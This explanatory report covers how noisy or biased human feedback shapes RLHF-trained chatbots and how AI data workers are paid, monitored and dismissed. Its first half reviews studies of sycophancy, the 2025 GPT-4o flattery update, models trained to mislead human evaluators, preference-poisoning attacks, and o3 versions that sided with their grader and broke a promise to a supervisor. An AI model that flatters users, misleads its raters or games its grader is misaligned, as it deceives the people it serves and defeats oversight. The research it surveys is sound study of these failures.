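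Experiments with deliberately spoiled labels fit this account fairly well. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, the comparisons Anthropic published with its 2022 assistant, after randomly swapping some of the labels. The average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for a larger one. The formula predicts 22% for an 80% preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models stayed competitive on a standard test when a quarter of the labels were random, though their performance fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

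Real datasets may be noisier than that. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, while *RLTHF* (2025) treated 25% of that dataset's labels as wrong because a model disagreed with them. Some of this "noise" is probably just difference in taste, and labels on ambiguous prompts are noisier.

Bias can reverse a preference that a larger amount of random error would leave intact. Suppose A is accurate and B is flattering, and careful raters still choose A 80% of the time. If the flattery sways 40% of the people who would have chosen A, A's share falls to 48% and B wins. If a fault instead flipped 40% of all choices at random, A would still win with 56%, even though more of the labels would be wrong (40% instead of 32%).

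More data makes the biased result worse. A would still come out ahead by luck about three times in ten with 100 comparisons, but almost never with 100,000. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that a shared bias can survive even when raters judge independently.

Hostile feedback can do harm in much smaller amounts. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that steer a model towards unwanted behaviour by reversing a small, carefully chosen set of preferences.

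### How training turns a slight lean into a habit

A reward model that slightly favours the wrong answer can produce a chatbot that gives it nearly every time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out why. If training perfectly maximised the score minus the penalty for straying from the original model, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to

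old probability × exp(score / β)

where β is again the strictness of the penalty.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, that answer scores about 0.49 higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by more than 130, so the chatbot agrees 98% of the time. If 62% of raters had preferred the correction, it would agree 0.3% of the time. Real training stops well short of these theoretical figures but moves the model in the same direction.

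Training therefore depends mostly on which answer scores higher, and less on the size of the gap. Random noise shrinks gaps but rarely reverses them, which helps explain why developers can tolerate so much of it.

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often public reward models favour the wrong answer. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a false answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They also had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

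### Do raters really reward flattery?

The best-known early evidence is an Anthropic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from three companies and found that all of them were sycophantic. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and gave up correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

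To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, and raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

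Sharma and colleagues also used Claude 2's reward model to score replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply above a correction that explained the mistake 45% of the time. The test was deliberately tough, since each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Training with this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters can't be the only cause.

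A newer study makes the case against raters look weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. They applied it to HH-RLHF, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset that collects a range of values from people in five countries.

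| How much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Sound factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the raters' apparent preference for flattery was a preference for answers that agreed with users who were right. A reward model may still learn that agreement itself is good, because its training data records which answer raters chose but not why. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to excuse, because voters clearly tended to prefer answers that agreed with users' mistaken moral claims, such as when a user had treated a friend badly and wanted to be told they hadn't.

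Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people like to hear that they are right. They haven't tested this, but OpenAI tried roughly this setup on a very large scale in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and admitted that the company had "focused too much on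 short-term feedback".

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably made the shift worse.

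OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company published no experiment that separated the effects. The thumbs ratings therefore probably contributed, but this is not proven. OpenAI's account is still unusually good evidence, because the company had full access to the training records and was admitting a mistake.

Before release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the test and trial results, and later described that as the wrong decision.

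The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had helped train the model. Behaviour that pleased users too much in training would also please them in the trial. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release checks. It promised to add one and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good.

### Can models learn to fool their raters?

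Training may also teach a model to make wrong answers look right. This would be worse than flattery, which is easy to recognise once somebody looks for it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelancing site Upwork and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

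Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions, and nobody saw the same question twice. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often people approved a wrong one.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Rise in approval of all answers |
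|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; a reward model based on people's judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions; a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. The evaluators made an effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. After training, the models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and their arguments were no longer self-contradictory. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that people wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less.

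Later work has cast serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original code and found that the training software had cut each passage to about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The chatbot usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

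The three then retrained the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49%, about the same as guessing, to 72%. With the newer model but the passages still cut short, accuracy was hardly better than guessing, although it no longer fell as the reward went up. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the other two versions. In the programming task, the software had cut about a third of the problems short, but they thought this was unlikely to explain most of that result.

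Wen's team stood by their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies also cut long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated real raters, who don't have time to check long sources.

The critics make the stronger case about the headline numbers, which probably overstate the effect when a model can learn to answer correctly. But Wen's team has a point about raters, since a layman judging specialised answers is much like a reward model that hasn't seen the passage. Chandna's team doesn't dispute that training on human feedback can encourage models to mislead people, and accepts that training on users' ratings has already done so.

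### Learning to please the grader

A model might even learn to work out what its grader wants. Such a model is hard to tell from an honest one, because both do the right thing whenever the grader rewards doing so.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model does what it believes its grader prefers. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If a model writes in whatever style it believes the grader likes,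 each copy will use the style it learned the grader prefers.

They used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither option was better. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader. When the documents instead described users and OpenAI's leaders as preferring different options, with no grader involved, the model's preference changed much less over the training run. This makes it less likely that later versions sided with the grader simply because they had become better at learning from documents.

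In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. With those preferences reversed, the rate was 9%. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

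The increase was smaller on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and for some comparisons it was uncertain or slightly negative. The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, so the study doesn't show that o3 was trying to please human raters.

An ordinary model picks up a bias from its grader's mistakes only where the training examples happen to reward it. A model that seeks reward could also apply what it has inferred about its grader to situations that never came up in training. For instance, if it had learned that its raters rarely check citations, it might invent them.

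### Do filtering, averaging and AI feedback solve the problem?

A developer might reply that bad feedback matters little because sensible companies don't train on raw ratings. They can average many judgements, filter out the bad ones, and use AI models for some of the judging.

For random noise, this is largely right. A developer who knows how often labels are flipped can even undo the effect exactly. In the opening example, subtracting 0.2 from 0.68 and dividing by 0.6 gives back the original 80%. Liu and colleagues list other remedies, such as label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain so that no single mistake has too much influence. *RLTHF* tested flipping all the labels that a model flagged as wrong, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries. Chatbots trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals.

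However, noise can be hard to notice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to alarm most quality checkers. With half the labels swapped, the labels held no information about quality, and the reward model scored answers partly by their length instead.

Averaging ratings doesn't reduce a bias that raters share, and filtering can make it worse. If most raters prefer flattery, a filter trained on their choices will flag the minority who prefer to be corrected. Accuracy tests won't reveal the problem if the test labels come from the same raters, because a reward model that has learned their bias will predict their choices well.

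AI feedback is the most serious of the three remedies, since it could in principle avoid human biases. Shapira and colleagues count their results as evidence for it. But somebody has to tell the AI judge what to value, and that can go wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable qualities that seemed likely to mislead a judge, such as empathy and social harmony, and had AI models turn them into rubrics. They trained a small model on rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each quality. Emphasising a quality raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. Among qualities chosen at random, some raised it and others lowered it, so AI judges don't always encourage flattery, but a developer can't assume that they are neutral. AI judges also make many of the same mistakes as each other, as Kohli's nine did.

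A bias is easier to correct once a developer has identified it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They haven't tried it on a chatbot, though Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when it was used to choose among finished answers. The method needs a reliable detector of improper agreement, because a model in training may learn forms of agreement that a poor detector misses.

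Developers can also change whom they ask for feedback and how they ask. Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured responses that agreed with mistaken moral claims, while Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured them. The two projects differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered, but the contrast suggests that human raters' preference for flattery isn't fixed.

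## How are data workers paid, watched and dismissed?

Data workers earn from less than $2 to $400 an hour, depending on where they live, what they know and who hires them. They fall roughly into three groups: employees of outsourcing firms in poorer countries, hourly staff and freelancers in rich countries, and professionals whom vendors recruit for their expertise. Nobody seems to have surveyed a random sample of any group, since only the vendors know who all the workers are.

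TIME magazine's 2023 investigation in Kenya is the best-known evidence on the first group. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), by a team from universities, an NGO and a union, adds a survey of 81 workers. The fullest source on the second group is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America. They surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Evidence on the professionals comes mostly from vendors and journalists.

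| | Outsourced employees in poorer countries | Hourly staff and freelancers in rich countries | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | TIME, 2023 (four workers and internal documents); *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, 2025 (81 workers) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 (160 workers) | Vendors' figures and press reports, 2025–26 |
| Pay | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax at Sama in Kenya | Median of $15 an hour | Up to $400 an hour for lawyers, but $16 to $21 on one large project |
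| Unpaid time | No good figures | 66% wait at least three hours a week for tasks, and only 30% earn anything for waiting | No good figures |
| Security | Short-term contracts | 31% have had a suspension | Projects can stop without warning |
| Harmful material | The whole job, in some cases | Employers asked 70% to sign a consent form for it | Little evidence either way |

### Sama's work for OpenAI

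In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Nairobi. Many described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in detail. Sama's workers labelled them so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise such material and keep it out of ChatGPT. Billy Perrigo reported this in TIME in January 2023, using internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

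OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama's most junior labellers took home at least $1.32 an hour, the figure that later accounts, such as one in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, tend to repeat. They could earn up to $1.44 by beating all their targets, and the analysts who checked their labels could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52.

Sama told TIME that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover buildings, benefits and managers. Workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some more than a thousand words long, but Sama said the target was 70. A worker has about two minutes per passage at 250 passages a shift, and nearly eight at 70.

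All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading about a man abusing an animal in front of a child. They were entitled to see counsellors but said the sessions were rare and unhelpful, and two said they could attend only group sessions. Sama called this incorrect and said staff could also see licensed therapists individually. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

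OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total. At $12.50 an hour, that buys 16,000 hours of work, or roughly ten weeks for each of the three dozen people involved. Paying each of them another $2 an hour would have cost about $32,000. OpenAI could easily have afforded this, so wages were low because Sama could find people in Nairobi who would accept them.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project in which it collected violent and sexual images for OpenAI, some of them illegal under American law. Sama said OpenAI had added the illegal categories to its instructions after work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted or opened such images. Most of the labellers moved to other projects and lost a bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit text, and some lost their jobs. Some of the people harmed by the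 work told managers that it had been a way to provide for their families.

### Kenya and the Philippines since 2023

In 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all work with sensitive content, including moderating Facebook posts. It still does other data work in Kenya. Digital Watch's *Human workers behind AI training raise new privacy concerns* describes contract workers in Nairobi who review images and videos from AI-powered devices, under strict confidentiality agreements, for a company whose clients include Meta.

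Data work extends well beyond Nairobi. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* found it in 43 of the continent's 55 countries, involving 17 major firms that mostly serve North American and European clients. Its 81 respondents worked on short-term contracts and under psychological stress. One co-author, Mophat Okinyi, had worked on Sama's OpenAI project. The sample was too small to represent the continent, and the researchers designed the questionnaire around the union's organising goals, so the study is more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, attributes the concentration of such work in poorer countries to high youth unemployment, few other jobs and weak regulation.

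Some outsourced workers don't have even a short contract. In March 2024 Remotasks, a Scale AI platform for simpler labelling, shut out its workers in Kenya with little notice. In 2023 The Washington Post interviewed 36 people who had worked for Remotasks in the Philippines, and all but two had had payments delayed, reduced or cancelled. Scale told the newspaper that such problems were extremely rare. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, cites a 2025 report in Equal Times about Filipinos who labelled data for Google's driverless-car division through Scale. The workers said they earned less than the legal minimum wage and had no health insurance.

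The strongest evidence of psychological harm concerns content moderators, who decide whether posts on social media should stay up. In 2024 Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 people who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them, with most cases severe. They had all joined a lawsuit over the work and volunteered for the assessment, so the rate may differ among their former colleagues. But a survey of 213 moderators by Ruth Spence and colleagues found more distress among those who saw disturbing material more often, as one would expect if the material was causing it.

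Labelling descriptions of abuse for an AI filter is very similar to content moderation, but comparing two cover letters isn't. There is no comparable evidence that ordinary preference comparisons traumatise anyone.

### Waiting for tasks in rich countries

The median worker in the American survey earns $15 an hour for 29 paid hours, or $435 a week. If that person also spends eight unpaid hours a week waiting for tasks, the rate falls to $11.76 an hour. About a quarter of respondents wait longer than eight hours, though some are paid for that time. Of those surveyed, 53% said they take qualifying tests unpaid, and a worker who passes may still get no work from the project.

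Unpaid time has lowered earnings far more on open platforms. In a 2018 study, Kotaro Hara and colleagues logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers. They found median earnings of about $2 an hour when they included time spent on tasks that workers abandoned or that buyers refused to pay for.

Only about a fifth of the American respondents were independent contractors. Their median pay was $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees, but they had no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime. Courts still disagree over who counts as an independent contractor. A quarter of all respondents relied on public assistance, and 22% had been homeless at some point because they couldn't afford housing.

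These figures probably make the workforce look somewhat worse off than it is. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks, and the questionnaire listed supporting worker organisations among its aims, which would attract people with complaints. The report is also careless in places. It gives the share of independent contractors as both 19% and 23%, and its headline claim that 87% of workers "regularly" get tasks they haven't had adequate training for includes people to whom this happens about once a month. Still, it happens to 46% at least weekly.

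Despite their complaints, respondents valued working from home and choosing their hours, and many wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. About a third had a disability. One rater of Google products had caught COVID three times in an on-campus job, with worse after-effects each time, and said that some colleagues need this kind of work because of a health condition. Other respondents fit the job around childcare or had made friends through it.

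Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* quotes statements that two vendors made to SOMO. Appen said it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers counselling. Scale AI said its platforms let contractors "choose when and how much they work", but this is true only while there are tasks to choose from. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, described leaving the computer on overnight and starting at 3 a.m. because good tasks had appeared.

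Workers also compete for tasks on Scale's Outlier platform, according to *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026), an article for the Italian outlet IrpiMedia. Outlier releases tasks in batches that many people can see, and the first to click gets the task. The article summarises interviews with 35 European workers by DiPLab, a research group on platform labour, and Reversing.Works, which does technical investigations for unions. Most of those interviewed had degrees, and they earned about €1,200 a month on average, some 30% below the local cost of living.

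Outlier had advertised pay of up to $30 or $40 an hour. At those rates, earning €1,200 a month would take only about 40 hours of paid work. Either the real rates were lower or, quite plausibly, there wasn't enough work to fill the hours people had set aside.

Having an employer doesn't guarantee secure work either. In September 2025 Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a vendor, had dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. Google replied that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the workers and were responsible for their working conditions. OpenAI had said much the same about Sama.

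### What professionals earn

Lawyers may get $400 an hour, but the average professional earns much less in total from this work than that rate suggests. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors $4 million a day, or about $133 each a day. In 2025 the company said its average pay was more than $85 an hour. If that still holds, the average contractor works for Mercor about 11 hours a week, which suits somebody with another job but won't replace a salary.

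Some large projects pay far below the average. In November 2025, according to press reports, Mercor abruptly ended a project for Meta called Musen, which had paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour, and invited them to join a very similar project at $16. These contractors could accept the 24% pay cut or leave, without the notice or severance that an employee who refused would usually have.

An advanced degree doesn't always lead to expert work. One respondent with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had recruited biology specialists but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without postgraduate degrees. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Outlier recruit from Brighton who was about to begin a doctorate in literature and wanted extra money. People like this belong partly to the second group and partly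 to the third, and their pay depends heavily on which project has room.

### When quality control goes wrong

Checks on raters' work can also cost honest workers money. Only 14% of the American respondents thought their employer had made its performance measures completely clear. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said a reviewer who lacked it had marked down one of their answers. Managers sometimes advised workers in that position to raise their average by submitting more good work rather than appeal, because appeals took too much labour.

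Of the 69% of respondents whose tasks come with an estimated time, more than half said it is often too short for accurate work. A rater at Telus, another vendor, described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video breaks the rules, even if the video lasts three hours. Raters who take ten minutes are still paid for five. Workers on Outlier told DiPLab that they had about twenty minutes for most tasks and lost half their pay if they ran over.

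A vendor needs a time limit, because otherwise raters could bill more hours by working slowly. But if the limit is too short, raters have a financial incentive to guess.

The most lopsided arrangement makes pay depend on how the model behaves. A former Outlier worker described projects in which people had two hours to provoke an AI system into misbehaving and earned nothing if they failed. Safer models therefore meant less pay for the same effort. This also gives workers who are running out of time a reason to report a failure that isn't one.

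Instructions can also prevent good work. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge and told them to rate the parts they understood. In a 2022 study of data work in Latin America, based on 210 instruction documents and interviews with 55 workers, managers and clients, Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada found that workers who depended on the income tended to follow instructions even when they doubted them. Workers who are afraid to disagree will tell a vendor about fewer of its mistakes.

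Even reliable workers are likely to fail a good test if they take it often enough. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time faces ten gold questions every week, with a pass mark of eight. The rater passes about 93% of the time but is slightly more likely than not to fail at least once in ten weeks. If the vendor suspends people only after two failures in a row, the chance of a wrongful suspension over the ten weeks falls to about 4%, and a rater who guesses every answer still has an 89% chance of being suspended after the first two tests.

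Of the respondents who had been suspended, 88% got no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker received a notice about breaking community guidelines, contacted support and got what seemed to be a standard reply. Three months later a friendly manager had the account restored, which suggests that an automated system had made a mistake and nobody had reviewed the case. Another worker knew of someone who lost access to nearly $1,000 in earnings and waited two years to get the account back.

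Vendors withhold explanations for suspensions partly so that cheats can't learn from them. Pawloski answered that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people". A vendor could give honest workers some protection without telling anybody how its detection works, by having a person review each suspension and paying for finished work in the meantime.

### The complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a Vienna-based privacy organisation, filed five complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of one Outlier worker, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In its statement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb says the company forces workers through an invasive biometric check and "clearly violates" their right to data protection. DiPLab and Reversing.Works supported the complaints,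 so the research on European workers and the legal case come partly from the same people.

The complaints allege that trackers from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook run on the site while people work. They also allege that workers must repeatedly prove their identity to a verification firm called Persona, using official documents and facial video, and that Scale never answered workers who asked for a copy of their own data, which the GDPR entitles them to.

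The most specific allegations concern trackers. According to *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026), the Dutch complaint includes a record of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, showing connections to seven tracking services. The French complaint alleges that one of these, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Companies often use such tools to replay visitors' sessions and find out where a website confuses them, but on Outlier the replays would show people at work. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" asked noyb's lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, quoted in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026).

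Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. It said it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, and that its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and make sure people get the right pay. It also said it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

The French, Italian and Dutch regulators have one complaint each, and Austria's has two. Rijo explains that a company with a main office in the EU would normally deal with one lead regulator, but Scale has no such office, so each worker complained to the regulator in their own country. No regulator had ruled by early November, and noyb gave no date for a decision. It has asked the regulators to investigate and consider fines.

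*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale's March 2026 privacy policy for Outlier allows the collection of selfies, facial measurements and identity documents. Under the same policy, Scale can pass personal details to advertising networks and social media companies for marketing purposes. Outlier may keep the identity data for up to two years after its last contact with the worker.

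According to a separate notice on screen monitoring, a tool used on some projects takes screenshots about once a minute, and these can include private messages or other people's details. Scale normally deletes the screenshots after seven days and says that the tool records no webcam footage or sound. Workers start the tool themselves and may refuse, but then they can't do paid sessions on that project.

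The notice also states that Scale's legal ground for these pictures under the GDPR is "legitimate interests", not consent. This means that its need for the data must outweigh the harm to the worker. That position fits poorly with a public defence that emphasises consent. It's probably the sounder legal argument, though, because European law requires people to give consent freely, and a worker who would lose paid hours by refusing isn't very free to refuse. Regulators will have to decide whether each kind of monitoring passes that balancing test, and the screen pictures may pass even if the advertising trackers don't.

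Automatic detection in this system can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single picture. A worker monitored for 20 hours a week produces about 62,000 pictures a year. If the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000 as a severe violation, the worker would have a 46% chance of a false alarm within the year. Scale publishes no error rate, so the real risk could be much lower or higher.

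### The Mercor breach

The data that vendors hold is vulnerable to hacking, as Mercor's contractors learned in spring 2026. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted code that collected passwords and other credentials in LiteLLM, a free tool that programmers use to connect their software to AI models. The people who discovered the code had it removed within hours, but programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. On 2 April, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Mercor had confirmed a breach linked to the attack, in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

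Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and demands money for it, claimed to have up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. It posted samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI system. Mercor told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, that it had moved quickly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were at work. It didn't answer specific questions about the gang's claims, so the amount of data stolen was still unconfirmed.

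Privacy lawsuits against Mercor followed the breach. The breach alone doesn't prove the company was careless, because the malicious code came through a tool that many other firms also trusted. A court would also want to know what data Mercor had collected, how long it had kept the data and who inside the company could access it.

Contractors had more to lose than most customers of a hacked website. To get work, people like Katya gave Mercor a CV, a recorded interview and the details for a background check, and installed monitoring software. An interview video shows a person's face, voice and career in one file, which would help a fraudster to impersonate them, and the victim can't change their face as they could a stolen password.

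### How much does a vendor need to know?

Vendors have good reason to check on workers, because some people rent out their accounts, as AlgorithmWatch found on Outlier, and some paste answers from chatbots. A single identity check at sign-up doesn't prevent renting, because the owner can pass it and then hand over the login. Vendors can respond with repeated face scans, and screenshots can reveal a chatbot in another window. But the account's owner can be present for each scan, and a worker can read a chatbot's answers off a phone.

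When cheats learn to avoid one check, the vendor has a reason to add another, and every honest worker then hands over more data. This explains face scans and screenshots much better than it explains advertising trackers. A TikTok pixel helps a company measure or target its advertisements but doesn't show whether a rater has read both answers, so a vendor could drop it without making cheating easier.

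How much a vendor needs to know about its workers also depends on what it is buying. It can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it, but if it wants Canadians' opinions, it has to establish that the raters are Canadian and that nobody has more than one account. Even then, it may only need a trusted outside firm to confirm those two facts once and delete the documents, so that passport scans can't be stolen later. That check wouldn't catch an account that is later transferred to someone else, and some cheating would get through.

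## What have courts, unions and lawmakers changed?

Most labour law protects only employees, so a vendor owes much less to people it hires as independent contractors. Misclassification means treating a worker who is legally an employee as an independent contractor. According to Clarkson Law Firm, which has sued two vendors, employees in California have a right to a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, prompt payment and reimbursement of business expenses. Independent contractors have none of these rights. American federal law lets employees, but not contractors, form a union and bargain collectively. Contractors who agree among themselves to demand a higher rate may break competition law, which can treat them as separate businesses fixing a price.

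It is less clear whether raters must be paid for waiting time. American employers generally have to pay for it only if workers must stay available and can't use the time as they like, and a rater who keeps refreshing a web page at home is a borderline case. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour also applies to average pay over the week. The median worker in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity earns well above that even after counting eight unpaid hours of waiting, so would have no federal minimum wage claim. California's minimum was $16.50 in 2025, so the median wage of $15 would be illegal there even before counting waiting time. Most of the survey's respondents were already employees, so employee status alone doesn't solve the problem.

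### The American lawsuits

In December 2024, Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI, the staffing firm HireArt and several Scale executives in San Francisco. He alleged that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). The complaint called Scale's control over its workforce "Orwellian" and alleged that Scale took screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates, and moved them to worse-paid projects without notice.

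California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, known as the ABC test. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an account by a law firm that represents employees, lists them:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control.
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business.
- C: the worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

The second condition would be particularly hard for Scale to meet, because it sells the data that these people labelled. Scale could argue that it only runs the software that matches people with tasks. Uber made a similar argument about its drivers, and a Californian appeals court rejected it in 2020, shortly before voters exempted app-based drivers from the test.

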